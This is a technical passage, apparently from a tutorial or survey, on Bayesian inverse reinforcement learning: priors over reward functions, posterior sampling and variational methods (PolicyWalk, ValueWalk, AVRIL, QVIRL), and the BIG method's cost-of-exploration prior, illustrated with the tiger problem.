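A stated prior can cover states that no expert visits, because the designer can include them. Vuorio and colleagues do this by asking for a separate prior on the reward of exploratory states. The designer doesn't need to be precise. Suppose a designer is 90% sure that the penalty for a hint is between 0.5 and 5, when the gold gives a reward of 10. A normal distribution over the logarithm of the penalty that fits this statement gives an average penalty of about 2. If hints are always correct and the tiger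 gives a reward of -100, listening is the better plan at any penalty below 54.9, so the average could be wrong by a factor of 20 without changing what the imitator does.

### Learning the prior from other tasks

A designer who can't put numbers on the rewards may have recordings of other tasks to base a prior on. If robots in 20 buildings have all avoided stairs and ignored carpets, it makes sense to start a robot in the next building with a prior that favors reward functions that penalize stairs and give carpets no weight.

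Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf formalise this idea with a *hyperprior*, which is a distribution over priors. Their model draws a prior from the hyperprior, then draws a reward function for each task from that prior. In each task, the expert follows a policy that depends on the reward function, and this policy produces the recordings. Bayesian inference works backwards from the recordings of all tasks to find which priors are plausible, and these priors then help to interpret the recordings of each task.

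They also offer a version that doesn't need a formula for how the expert picks actions. It starts from a belief about how much return the expert's policy might be losing, compared with the best policy. For each possible loss ε, it collects all the reward functions under which the policy loses less than ε from every starting state, and it then averages over ε. The computer does this with K policies sampled in light of the recordings. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proved that for a finite set of reward functions with values between 0 and 1, the expected error in the estimated value of a state is at most

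(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 - γ)√K)

With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 samples, the bound is about 0.7, on a scale where values can reach 20. The theorem bounds only the error from sampling, not the error from a bad hyperprior.

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a prior for rewards that a neural network computes from images. Their method looks for starting parameters θ from which the network can learn any of the training tasks quickly. For each task, the program takes a gradient step on some of the demonstrations:

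φ = θ - α∇L(θ)

Here L measures how badly the reward fits these demonstrations, and α is the step size. The program then checks how well the new parameters φ fit the task's remaining demonstrations, and adjusts θ to improve that fit across all tasks. In a new task it starts from θ and takes up to about 20 steps. Since a few small steps keep the parameters close to θ, θ works like the mean of a Gaussian prior, with a width that depends on the step size and the number of steps. The correspondence is exact for a linear model with a quadratic measure of fit, but, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, it is only a coarse approximation for a deep network.

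The method was tested in simulated houses, where an agent had to go to an object or carry it to another place. After training on 1,004 tasks, the method was given five demonstrations of each new task. With new combinations of objects and places in familiar houses, the agent succeeded in 77% of tasks, compared with 65% for maximum-entropy IRL starting from random parameters. In unfamiliar houses, the rates were 83% and 77%. Behavioural cloning succeeded in 4% of tasks in familiar houses and 9% in unfamiliar ones. Experience from other tasks did not always help, since training one reward network on all the tasks and then fine-tuning it gave 61% success in familiar houses, less than the 65% achieved from random parameters.

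Even if no expert visits a state in the current task, an imitator can learn its reward from other tasks where experts do visit it. For example, a fruit sorter who has to judge ripeness by eye might turn each fruit over, which reveals roughly how large the penalty for turning a fruit is. But if the experts in all the tasks have the same privileged information, none of them ever listens for the tiger. A program that treats unvisited states as bad will then infer a low reward for hints in every task, and a prior learned from these errors will put high probability on hints being bad.

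### Reading a designer's reward as evidence

Engineers often write a reward function by hand and test it in a few environments. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat this reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than take it literally.

Inverse Reward Design gives the example of a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests it on maps with dirt and grass, and never thinks of lava. If the robot later finds lava on the shortest path, its written reward may not penalise crossing it. But the robot knows which maps the designer used. On those maps, a reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour, so the robot can't infer anything about lava from the lack of such a penalty.

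To turn this into a formula, they assume that the designer is more likely to write a reward function w̃ if it leads to behaviour that is good by the designer's true reward function w in the training environment. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(βw·φ̃) / Z(w)

where φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot encounters on average when it follows w̃ in the training environment. The parameter β is now the designer's reliability, and Z(w) is a sum of the same exponential over all the reward functions that the designer could have written. One of their approximations has a simple interpretation. The robot imagines that it has received β demonstrations of the behaviour that w̃ produces and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them, so a written reward becomes a stack of recordings.

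The training maps contain no lava, so its entry in φ̃ is zero, as it would be for any other reward function the designer could have written. The weight of lava therefore drops out of the exponential and Z(w), and remains only in the prior, P(w). *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, accordingly requires only that the space of true rewards have a prior that the robot can update.

The robot learns from this inference which weights nobody has tested. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then had it judge each cell by the worst of the reward functions it still considered possible, because planning with the average would have discarded this uncertainty. In maps with 5% lava, their robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava sensor and had to rely on raw measurements that look different on lava. They also point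 out that this caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

A hint that no expert uses presents the same problem as that pot of gold. If the designer tested the written reward only on an agent that could see where the tiger was, the weight of the hint had no effect on the test, and the imitator has only its prior to go on. If that prior allows a penalty of 100 for listening, then under worst-case planning at γ = 0.99, listening is worth about -89 and opening a random door about -45, so the cautious imitator would open a door at random.

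The result is better if the designer tests the reward on an agent with the imitator's limited view. Suppose the designer writes a penalty of 1, watches the agent listen until one door leads by three, and is satisfied. If the designer is reliable, the true penalty is probably between about 0.24 and 1.7, the same range that recordings of an expert without privileged information would give. The written penalty is then useful evidence about a state that no expert visited, because the designer watched an agent that had to visit it.

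### Taking the prior from language

People also describe what they want in words. Xu and colleagues took their simulated houses from earlier work by Justin Fu and colleagues, which combined IRL with written instructions. In that work, an instruction such as "bring the cup to the bedroom" helps to determine the reward. The instruction narrows down the goal, but speakers rarely mention the penalty for looking around on the way, because they take it for granted.

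A large language model could fill in some of what speakers take for granted. An engineer could describe the orchard to it, fix a scale by saying that a ripe fruit is worth 10, and ask for low, middle and high estimates of the penalty for turning a fruit on the branch. Fitting a distribution to the three numbers gives a prior, just as it does with a human designer's estimates. The engineer could also use the model only to choose features, such as the time that turning a fruit takes and the bruising it may cause, and infer the weights from the recordings.

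Written text covers exploration, which the recordings leave out. People write about squeezing avocados and testing the depth of a stream with a stick, and they often explain when it is worth the trouble. That makes text a promising source of information about the states that experts skip. A language model trained on it is less reliable for exact numbers. It may correctly indicate that turning a fruit takes little effort but not whether the penalty should be 0.1 or 1 for this robot, whose arm may be much slower than a human hand. One check is to compare the model's estimates with penalties that can be inferred from the recordings, such as the penalty for walking to the next tree. If those estimates are accurate, its estimate for the unvisited state deserves more trust, although the errors may not be of similar size.

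### Whether the prior smuggles in the answer

An obvious objection is that the designer wanted the imitator to listen, wrote a prior under which listening loses little reward, and then presented the result as something the imitator learned. The objection is correct about how much reward is lost by listening to the hint. Vuorio and colleagues themselves write that the problem could not be solved without prior information about how much reward is lost by exploring.

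Every method that produces a plan has to favour some of the penalties that fit the recordings over others, even if nobody has chosen a prior. Maximum-entropy IRL, for example, has no setting for the penalty for a hint, but it still arrives at one, which is far too high in the tiger problem. Writing the preference down as a distribution lets other people examine it. They can draw reward functions from the prior, compute the best plan for each, and see whether any of the plans are absurd. They can also change the numbers to find the penalty at which the plan changes. If it changes at 54.9 and nobody involved believes the penalty is above 5, the exact form of the prior isn't worth arguing about, but if it changes at 1.2, they should measure the penalty.

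This defence is weaker when the designer keeps adjusting the prior until the imitator behaves as desired. The designer is then programming the behaviour indirectly, and the demonstrations may contribute very little. Running the imitator on the prior alone helps show how much they contribute. In the tiger problem, suppose the rewards for the gold and the tiger have the same prior, with mean 0, and the reward for asking for a hint has mean -1. Without demonstrations, both doors have the same expected reward whatever the imitator hears, so asking for a hint only lowers the expected total by 1, and the imitator opens a door at once. It starts to listen only after learning from the demonstrations that one of the two outcomes is much better than the other, which was not in the prior.

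## Updating the prior with demonstrations

Once a designer has chosen a prior over reward functions, the imitator updates it with Bayes' theorem. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability that an expert with that reward function would have acted as the recordings show. Ramachandran and Amir assume that better actions are exponentially more likely and that the expert's choices are independent of each other once the reward function is given. The posterior is then

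P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × ∏ [exp(βQ(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b; R))]

The product runs over D, the set of recorded state-action pairs. The sum runs over every action b available in state s, and Q(s, a; R) is the Q-value of action a in state s when the reward function is R. The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same for every reward function.

The formula assumes that the expert already knows the environment. If the expert explored to learn about it, the imitator would take this as evidence that exploring is rewarding in itself.

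### How demonstrations move the odds

For example, an imitator might consider two candidate reward functions, A and B, equally probable. In a state with two actions, the one the expert chose has a Q-value 1 higher than the alternative under A, but the same Q-value under B. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, the probability of that choice is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, under A and 0.5 under B. Each such demonstration therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.88/0.5, or about 1.76. Three demonstrations raise the odds from even to about 5.5 to 1, and the probability of A from 50% to about 85%.

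Choosing the other action would divide the odds by 4.2, enough to cancel about two and a half demonstrations in favour of A. This asymmetry grows with β. At β = 10, a demonstration in favour of A almost doubles the odds, and it can't do more than that because B already gives the action a probability of one half. A single choice of the other action divides the odds by about 11,000. An imitator that assumes a very reliable expert can therefore abandon the correct reward function after one mistake by the expert.

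The denominators also matter because they depend on the reward function, although Ramachandran and Amir fold them into one normalising constant. Without them, adding 1 to the Q-values of both actions under B would multiply B's odds by about 400 over three demonstrations, even though B would still give the two actions equal probability. The later methods described below all keep the denominators.

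If two reward functions give every action of the expert the same probability, recordings never change their prior odds. This is true of penalties of 1 and 60 for listening to the tiger if the expert is perfect. Under the formula, how much the recordings change the odds between these penalties depends on β. With γ at 0.99 and a β of 100, the expert would practically never listen under either penalty, and 100 recordings without listening leave the odds unchanged to more than 40 decimal places. With a β of 1, an expert facing the smaller penalty would listen on about a quarter of first moves, so the same 100 recordings multiply the odds in favour of the larger penalty by about four trillion.

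### Why the posterior is hard to compute

Comparing two reward functions is easy, but an imitator usually has to consider infinitely many. To turn the products above into probabilities, it has to divide by their total over all reward functions, which is an integral with one dimension for each unknown reward. It also has to solve a planning problem to get the Q-values for each reward function it considers. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when an environment requires a neural network, solving the planning problem once can take hours, and a sampling method may have to do it thousands of times.

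The posterior can also have several peaks. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which the expert keeps taking an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in any one of the three could explain this behavior. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean because returning only the highest peak would leave out the other two explanations.

Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, estimates the mean with *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk that spends time near each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step has four parts:

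1. Pick a neighbouring reward function on a grid.
2. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the new rewards, which only requires solving linear equations.
3. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, find the new best policy by improving the old one, which usually takes a few rounds.
4. Move to the new reward function if its posterior probability is higher. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one.

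The algorithm uses only this ratio, so the integral cancels. Averaging the reward functions along the walk gives an estimate of the posterior mean.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that, under a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows no faster than the square of the number of states N. The proof requires the maximum reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They argue that this is not really a restriction, because the rewards can be scaled up afterwards. But shrinking all rewards at a fixed β has the same effect on the likelihood as keeping the rewards and shrinking β. The guarantee therefore covers the case where the imitator assumes a less reliable expert as N grows, and it doesn't show that the walk is fast when β stays the same.

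### Starting from the Q-values

It takes a planning algorithm to get from rewards to Q-values, but only one line of arithmetic to get back:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) - γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each s′. In the tiger problem with γ at 0.99, if opening the right door from a hint state has a Q-value of 8.9 and standing in front of the gold is worth 10, the reward in the hint state must be 8.9 - 0.99 × 10 = -1.

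*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, a sampler that moves through sets of Q-values instead of reward functions. At each step it computes the likelihood directly from the Q-values, derives the rewards, and looks up their prior probability. Since the prior is a density over rewards, the sampler also has to correct for how the conversion from Q-values to rewards stretches or compresses the space, although leaving the correction out made little difference in practice. Because the calculation involves no planning, the sampler can also compute its gradient. It uses the gradient to propose distant sets of Q-values that are still probable, a technique called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

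Successive points of a random walk resemble each other, so Bajgar and colleagues measured speed as the time needed to obtain as much information as one independent sample would give. On a grid with 144 states, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds, a version of PolicyWalk with gradient-based proposals took 18 seconds, and ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds. On a grid with nine states, ValueWalk was only about four times as fast as PolicyWalk. The samples from the two methods showed no significant differences there, as expected, since both methods sample from the same posterior.

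The nine-state grid also shows that a full posterior captures how the rewards of different states depend on each other, which separate estimates for each state would miss. The expert walked to a corner where the episode ends. The reward there was 10, but the posterior also allowed slightly negative values. An expert might go to the corner to collect a reward or to escape penalties elsewhere, so the corner's reward can be negative only if other rewards are negative too.

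ValueWalk is still slow in larger environments. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, training took 2 to 19 hours. AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar introduced three years earlier, took 1 to 5 minutes.

### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

AVRIL is fast because it uses *variational inference*, which approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. A neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and these define a distribution q(R). Ideally, the program would maximise the average log-probability of the demonstrations under q, minus a measure of how far q is from the prior (the *KL divergence*). Computing the first term again requires the Q-values for every reward function possible under q.

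Chan and van der Schaar avoid this problem by training a single Q-function alongside q. Their objective adds up, over the recorded steps,

log P(a | s) - KL(q, prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) - γQ(s′, a′))

The first term is the log of the softmax probability that the single Q-function assigns to the expert's actions. The last term ties that Q-function to the rewards, since it is high when the Q-values imply a reward that is probable under q. The designer sets the strength of this tie by choosing λ.

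On intensive care records, AVRIL agreed with doctors' decisions about ventilation in 89.1% of held-out cases, compared with 87.3% for behavioural cloning. When the decision also included antibiotics, the figures were 75.4% and 70.0%. These results show that AVRIL predicts actions well, but they don't show whether its uncertainty about the rewards is accurate.

AVRIL uses a single Q-function, which cannot represent the range of Q-values that different reward functions would produce. Tying the rewards to it makes the posterior too narrow. The original AVRIL also learns only from the recorded transitions, with no model of where other actions lead. When Bajgar and colleagues ran it on a grid where the expert walks around an obstacle with a reward of -30, its reward estimate for the obstacle was no lower than for most other states. In the tiger problem, the expert never meets the tiger, so such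 a method would have no recordings from which to update the reward for meeting it.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL; Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, approximates the posterior over the Q-values themselves. It trains a neural network that gives each state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space. The closer two pairs are in that space, the more strongly their Q-values are correlated. These correlations are essential because the expert's choices reveal differences between Q-values but not their overall level, so the imitator can be very unsure about two Q-values and almost certain about which is larger.

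The program then needs the probability of the expert's action, averaged over the uncertain Q-values. No exact formula exists, so QVIRL uses an approximation. For two actions it is

P(a) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(-βm / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)))

where m is the mean of the Q-value lead and v is its variance. In the earlier example, with a lead of 1 and a β of 2, the probability is 0.88 if the lead is certain. If its variance is 1, the probability falls to about 0.79.

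To compare the result with the prior, QVIRL converts Q-values to rewards, as ValueWalk does. The conversion includes a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian that has approximately the same mean and variance, using a method Charles Clark published in 1961. The rewards are then Gaussian, and QVIRL can compute their KL divergence from a Gaussian prior directly.

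Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. They used samples from ValueWalk as the reference posterior. If a method's uncertainty is accurate, its 90% intervals should contain the true value about 90% of the time. The last column gives the true return of a policy planned with the posterior mean, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100.

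| Method | True reward within the 90% interval | Expert's action probability within the 90% interval | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 91% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 91% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52% | 73% | -22.2 |

AVRIL did badly, although Bajgar and colleagues had given it a model of the grid and tuned λ on ten other grids. In a smaller grid, the reference posterior had standard deviations between 40 and 64, while AVRIL's, with λ at 0.2, were below 0.2 in five of the nine states. When λ was raised to 0.5, almost all of AVRIL's standard deviations collapsed to zero, and when it was lowered to 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior.

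The test favoured QVIRL because the grids' rewards came from the same Gaussian distribution it used as its prior, and it was given the expert's true β. The results therefore show that QVIRL computes the posterior accurately, but not that its intervals would contain the truth if the prior were wrong. Bajgar and colleagues also tested incorrect values of β. They found that assuming a slightly less reliable expert (a lower β) does less harm than assuming a more reliable one, and with few recordings it worked better than the true value. These grids had no imitation gap, but in the tiger problem, which does, too low a β can do harm because it inflates the inferred penalty for listening.

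QVIRL also learned two Atari games from screen pixels, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had demonstrated. With 20 recorded games of Pong, it scored 19.7 on average, compared with 19.1 for behavioural cloning, -5.2 for AVRIL and 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single Q-function. In Space Invaders, it scored 701, compared with 597 for behavioural cloning, 658 for AVRIL and 740 for IQ-Learn. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor.

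Nobody has a reference posterior for these games, so we can't check whether QVIRL's uncertainty is as accurate there as on the grids. Outside small grids, QVIRL needs a weight that balances the fit to the expert against closeness to the prior, and Bayes' theorem no longer determines this weight. QVIRL trains its posterior only where it has data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding transitions from other sources, such as the imitator's own practice runs. For a hint state, these would be the only transitions available.

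### Adding the hidden context

All the methods so far assume that every recording comes from the same environment. The tiger problem shows what goes wrong if the environment has a hidden context θ and the imitator averages over it. In the averaged environment, each door leads to the gold half the time, so both doors have the same Q-value whatever the rewards are. The likelihood of opening door 1 rather than door 2 is then one half, so the imitator can't learn that gold is better than a tiger, however many recordings it sees.

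Vuorio and colleagues therefore condition the likelihood of each recording on its context. Their method, BIG (Bayesian solution to the Imitation Gap), models the reward as a weighted sum of known features, ν(s, a)·ω, and puts the Gaussian prior with mean ω₀ and variance σ₀² on the weights ω.

A weighted sum allows a shortcut called *successor features*. For a given policy, let Ψ(s, a, θ) be the discounted total of each feature that the agent should expect after taking action a in state s in context θ. The Q-value is then

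Q(s, a, θ) = Ψ(s, a, θ)·ω

In the tiger problem, where each state has its own feature, an expert who listens once and then opens the right door collects 0.99 of the hint feature and 0.98 of the gold feature. With weights of -1 for the hint and 10 for the gold, the Q-value is -0.99 + 9.80, or about 8.8. If the hint's weight changes to -60, the Q-value becomes about -49.6. The program computes this new value with one multiplication per feature, without planning again.

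The shortcut works only while the policy stays the same. When the weights change enough to make another policy better, the successor features have to change too. BIG therefore alternates between updating the successor features and updating the weights, with smaller steps for the weights. It learns the successor features partly from the recordings and partly from a simulator, where the imitator can find out what happens after it listens. In the experiments, half of the actions in the simulator were random.

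The probability of the expert's action now depends on the context:

P(a | s, θ, ω) = exp(Ψ(s, a, θ)·ω / α) / Σ exp(Ψ(s, b, θ)·ω / α)

The temperature α is 1/β. The imitator isn't told the context of a recording, so it has to infer the context from what happened. In the tiger problem, a single step is enough, because if the expert opened door 1 and found gold, the tiger was behind door 2. When several contexts could have produced the recording, BIG averages over them.

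To find the most probable weights, BIG repeatedly draws a recorded state and action and takes the step

ω ← ω + η[n(Ψ(s, a, θ) - Σ P(b | s, θ, ω)Ψ(s, b, θ)) - (ω - ω₀)/ς₀²]

where η is the step size, n is the total number of recorded steps, and ς₀² is σ₀²/α. The expression in the inner brackets compares the features that follow the expert's action with those that the current weights predict. If the expert's action leads to more gold than predicted, the weight of gold rises. The last term pulls every weight towards its prior mean, and pulls harder when the prior is narrow. A feature that the expert's actions and the predictions yield equally often therefore ends up with exactly the weight that the designer gave it.

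The steps lead to the peak of the posterior, ω*. BIG then approximates the whole posterior with a Gaussian centred on the peak, which is called a *Laplace approximation*. The covariance in the paper's theorem is missing a minus sign and an inverse. The correct formula is

C = -[∇² log P(ω* | D)]⁻¹

where ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. A case with one weight and no recordings confirms this. The second derivative of the log prior is -1/σ₀², and only its negative inverse gives back the prior variance σ₀². The printed version would give a negative variance. This doesn't affect the policies in the paper, because BIG plans with the mean reward and never uses the covariance for that.

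If the contexts are known and the successor features stay fixed, the formula becomes

C = [I/σ₀² + β² Σ Cov(Ψ)]⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over the recorded steps, and Cov(Ψ) measures how much the successor features vary across the actions that the model considers likely. When the model is certain what the expert will do, this term is zero and the recording doesn't narrow the posterior at all.

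The Laplace approximation can be poor for the hint's weight. Suppose this weight has a prior with mean -1 and standard deviation 10, the other rewards are known, γ is 0.99 and β is 100. The posterior still peaks at -1 after the recordings, so the approximation puts 46% of the probability on values above 0.1, at which the expert would have listened. The exact posterior excludes almost all of these values, and its mean is about -8.3. Vuorio and colleagues justify the approximation with a theorem that posteriors approach a Gaussian as data accumulate. The theorem requires data that would eventually determine every weight, but recordings of a perfect expert never determine the hint's weight. BIG avoids this problem by giving the hint a separate prior after the update.

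### An experiment on ignoring the context

Vuorio and colleagues tested whether inferring the context matters in a small environment where an expert moves in a loop. On each lap, the expert passes through s₁ or s₂ on the way to s₃, which has a reward of 2. The reward in s₂ is -1, so the expert goes through s₁ whenever that route is open. In the context θ = 0, which has probability 0.9, the route through s₁ is closed and the expert must go through s₂.

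The expert prefers s₁, but the route to it is blocked in nine out of ten recordings, so an imitator that ignores the context sees an expert who usually chooses s₂. Vuorio and colleagues also worked through a simpler version by hand, with a program that rewards states in proportion to how often the expert visits them. With this nine-to-one split, the program would give s₂ nine times the reward of s₁. An imitator that knows when the route was open learns the right order from the remaining tenth of the recordings, because only those contain a choice between the two states.

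Across eight random seeds, a policy trained on the rewards that BIG inferred did as well as one trained on the true rewards, and the inferred rewards put s₁, s₂ and s₃ in the right order. When the program did not infer the context, it gave s₁ and s₂ about the same reward, and the resulting policy did not take the route through s₁ even when that route was open.

The experiment shows that the likelihood has to account for the context. Vuorio and colleagues supplied the exact probability of each context given the recording, so the experiment doesn't show that a program can work out the context by itself. They suggest variational inference for cases where that probability is unknown, but did not use it in their experiments.

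### What the temperature does to the rewards

The temperature α affects how far apart the inferred rewards end up. Vuorio and colleagues explain this with a three-state example. From s₀, one action leads to s₁, where the reward is 1, and the other leads to s₂, where it is -1. The agent then stays where it is. The context determines which action leads to which state, and the expert knows the context, so it always reaches s₁.

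Suppose both weights start at a prior mean of 0. The model then gives s₁ and s₂ equal probability, so the first step raises the weight of s₁ and lowers that of s₂ by the same amount. The later steps depend on α. If α is close to zero, even a slightly higher weight for s₁ makes the model predict with certainty that the expert will go there. The predictions then match the demonstrations, which stop pushing the weights apart, and the prior draws them back together. If α is very large, the model keeps giving s₁ and s₂ equal probability whatever their weights are, so the demonstrations push the weights further apart at every step until the pull of the prior balances the push.

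This description holds only if ς₀², which equals σ₀²/α, stays fixed. Raising α while keeping ς₀² fixed requires widening the designer's prior. The table shows the gap between the two weights at the peak of the posterior for ten recorded choices and γ = 0.5. The true gap is 2.

| Temperature α | Gap with ς₀² fixed at 1 | Gap with σ₀² fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
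| 100 | 9.5 | 0.10 |

If the prior is held fixed, the gap is small at both very low and very high temperatures. At a low temperature, a small gap is enough to explain the expert's choices. At a high temperature, the model treats the choices as mostly noise, so they barely move the weights from the prior mean.

In their tiger experiment, Vuorio and colleagues set the temperature α to 0.01 and ς₀² to 100, which makes σ₀² equal to 1. A Q-value lead of 0.1 then makes the better of two actions about 22,000 times as likely as the other. The demonstrations therefore provide little evidence that the rewards for gold and tiger differ by anything close to the true 110. BIG rescales the inferred rewards to a range the designer chooses, here -100 to 10, before it sets the reward for listening.

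## A prior on what exploration costs

BIG's update on the demonstrations assigns a reward to every state, including the hint states, which no expert enters. The rewards for the hint states are unreliable because the program lowers them only to explain why the expert stays away. In its second phase, BIG replaces them with the designer's estimate, which Vuorio and colleagues express as a probability distribution called the *cost-of-exploration prior*.

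### Rescaling and overwriting

The second phase has four steps:

1. Choose a lowest reward r_min and a highest reward r_max, and rescale the inferred rewards to lie between them.
2. List the state-action pairs where the imitator may explore. Rewards in the tiger problem depend only on the state, so the list there consists of the two hint states, T₁ and T₂.
3. Replace the inferred reward of every pair on the list with k × r_max, where k is at least r_min/r_max and less than 1.
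4. Choose a prior for k and average over it.

The imitator then plans with this reward function:

r(s, a) = r_max × E[k], if the pair (s, a) is on the list

r(s, a) = ν(s, a)·ω̄, for all other pairs

E[k] is the mean of k under the prior, ν(s, a) stands for the features of the pair, and ω̄ for the rescaled weights.

The table shows how these steps change the rewards in the tiger problem. The inferred rewards are the values at the peak of the posterior after 100 recordings, computed with the temperature and prior variance that Vuorio and colleagues used. The starting and terminal states keep a reward of 0. The rescaling maps the lowest of the three rewards to -100 and the highest to 10, and the prior on k has a mean of -0.1.

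| State | Inferred | Rescaled | Combined | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.062 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tiger | -0.060 | -69 | -69 | -100 |
| Hint | -0.108 | -100 | -1 | -1 |

After the rescaling, a hint has the lowest reward of any outcome, so an imitator that planned with these rewards would open a door at random. Replacing the hint's reward alone makes the imitator listen until one door has three more hints than the other, which is also the best plan under the true rewards. The tiger's reward ends up at -69 because the hint takes the lowest value in the range. A designer can avoid this by rescaling only the rewards of pairs that are not on the list.

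### What k means

The reward for exploring is k times the best reward. If the gold is worth 10, a k of -0.1 is a penalty of 1 per hint. With a k of 0, listening only delays the gold, and with a k of -10, it is as bad as the worst outcome. Vuorio accordingly defines the cost of exploration as relative, comparing a visit to a state that the expert never visits with staying in the states that it does. Different pairs can have different values of k. For the robot among the ledges, a designer might choose -0.01 for turning on the spot and -0.1 for creeping forward.

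The imitator gathers information until it is nearly certain when k is high, and guesses when k is low. It maximises its expected return whatever k is, so k changes how much gathering information reduces that return, not the imitator's attitude to risk. Vuorio and colleagues, however, describe the difference in behaviour as one of risk aversion.

The upper limit of 1 suits tasks where success brings r_max at every later step. An expert that put off success for one step to explore would lose r_max and gain k × r_max, so it would never explore if k is below 1. In the tiger problem, the gold brings its reward only once, so the limit is much lower. At γ = 0.99, the recordings rule out hint rewards above 0.1, and so any k above 0.01.

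The designer can therefore check a proposed k by computing whether an expert who knows θ would still act as it does in the recordings. Vuorio and colleagues write that their replacement step preserves the optimal policy. That is true for the expert only if k passes this check, and the step is supposed to change the imitator's policy.

The formula also requires a positive r_max. If a task gives a reward of -1 at every step until the job is done and 0 afterwards, the highest reward is 0, so k × r_max is 0 for every k. The designer would then have to specify the exploration penalty directly.

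### Three beliefs and what changes them

The cost-of-exploration prior specifies where the imitator can look to learn the tiger's location and how much reward it loses by looking. The prior contains no information about the location itself, so the same prior works for both arrangements of the doors, and the designer doesn't need to know which one is real. To interpret a hint, the imitator also needs a model of how the hints depend on θ, which it can learn in the simulator.

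BIG therefore works with three separate beliefs:

| Belief about | Where it starts | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward weights ω | The designer's prior on the weights | Demonstrations, before deployment |
| The context θ | How often each context occurs in the simulator | The results of the imitator's own actions, during deployment |
| The reward for exploring, k | The designer's prior on k | Nothing |

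During deployment, the imitator updates its belief about θ with Bayes' theorem:

P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ P(s′ | s, a, θ)

The history h contains all states and actions so far, and the product runs over its steps. If each hint is right 85% of the time, one hint raises the probability of an arrangement from 50% to 85%. A second hint that agrees raises it to 97%, and a third to 99.5%.

By the same theorem, the imitator's belief about k, the penalty for a hint, stays the same no matter how many hints it receives. What the imitator hears depends on θ and on its own actions but not on k, so every value of k makes the history equally probable. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would receive the penalty with the first hint and could learn from it, but BIG's imitator never observes a reward. The demonstrations don't change the belief about k either, because BIG introduces k only after it has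 finished using them.

If the robot had a sensor that measured part of the penalty, such as the battery charge that an inspection uses, it could learn about k while operating. BIG would need an extra likelihood for those measurements.

### Why only the mean of k matters

Since no observation changes the belief about k, the imitator's plan depends on the prior only through its mean. Vuorio and colleagues derive this for a single step, which is enough because a return is a sum of rewards. For a pair on the list,

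E[r | h, a] = E[k × r_max | h] = r_max × E[k | h] = r_max × E[k]

The first equality holds because BIG models the reward as k × r_max plus noise that averages to zero. The second factors out the constant r_max. The third holds because k is independent of the history.

For example, one designer might be certain that k is -0.1, another might consider every value between -0.2 and 0 equally likely, and a third might put 99% of the probability on 0 and 1% on -10. All three priors have a mean of -0.1, so the imitator makes the same plan and listens about four times on average. Under the third prior, this plan has a 1% chance of losing about 400 in total. An imitator that observed its rewards would find out after one hint and could stop listening, but BIG's imitator would keep listening.

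The designer can therefore focus on the mean of the prior on k and ignore its shape. This must be the mean of the penalties themselves, not of their logarithms. If penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10 are equally likely, the imitator should plan with their mean, 3.7, rather than the middle value, 1.

The imitator can't replace its belief about the context with an average in the same way, because hints change that belief and the change affects how the imitator acts.

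### Whether demonstrations and this prior are enough

Besides expert demonstrations and the prior on exploration cost, Vuorio and colleagues' algorithm takes as inputs the probability of each context, a way to infer the context from a recording, and the bounds r_min and r_max. It also needs a simulator and a set of reward features. They omit these requirements when they write that in each experiment they can recover suitable rewards from "only expert demonstrations and the cost of exploration prior".

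The choice of r_min determines how bad failure is compared with exploring. Vuorio and colleagues justify the rescaling by noting that, with an infinite horizon, a linear transformation of the reward function leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But BIG then overwrites some of the rewards with values that depend on r_max and k, not on r_min.

Suppose r_max is 10, the mean of k is -0.1 and the tiger's reward is r_min. The best plan is then to listen until one door leads by two hints if r_min is -10, three if it is -100 and four if it is -1000. The recordings and the prior on k are the same in all three cases. Only the ratio of r_min to r_max matters, because doubling both bounds would also double the reward for a hint and leave the best plan unchanged.

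An imitator can learn from recordings of a perfect expert that gold is better than a tiger, but not how much better, so the designer sets this ratio.

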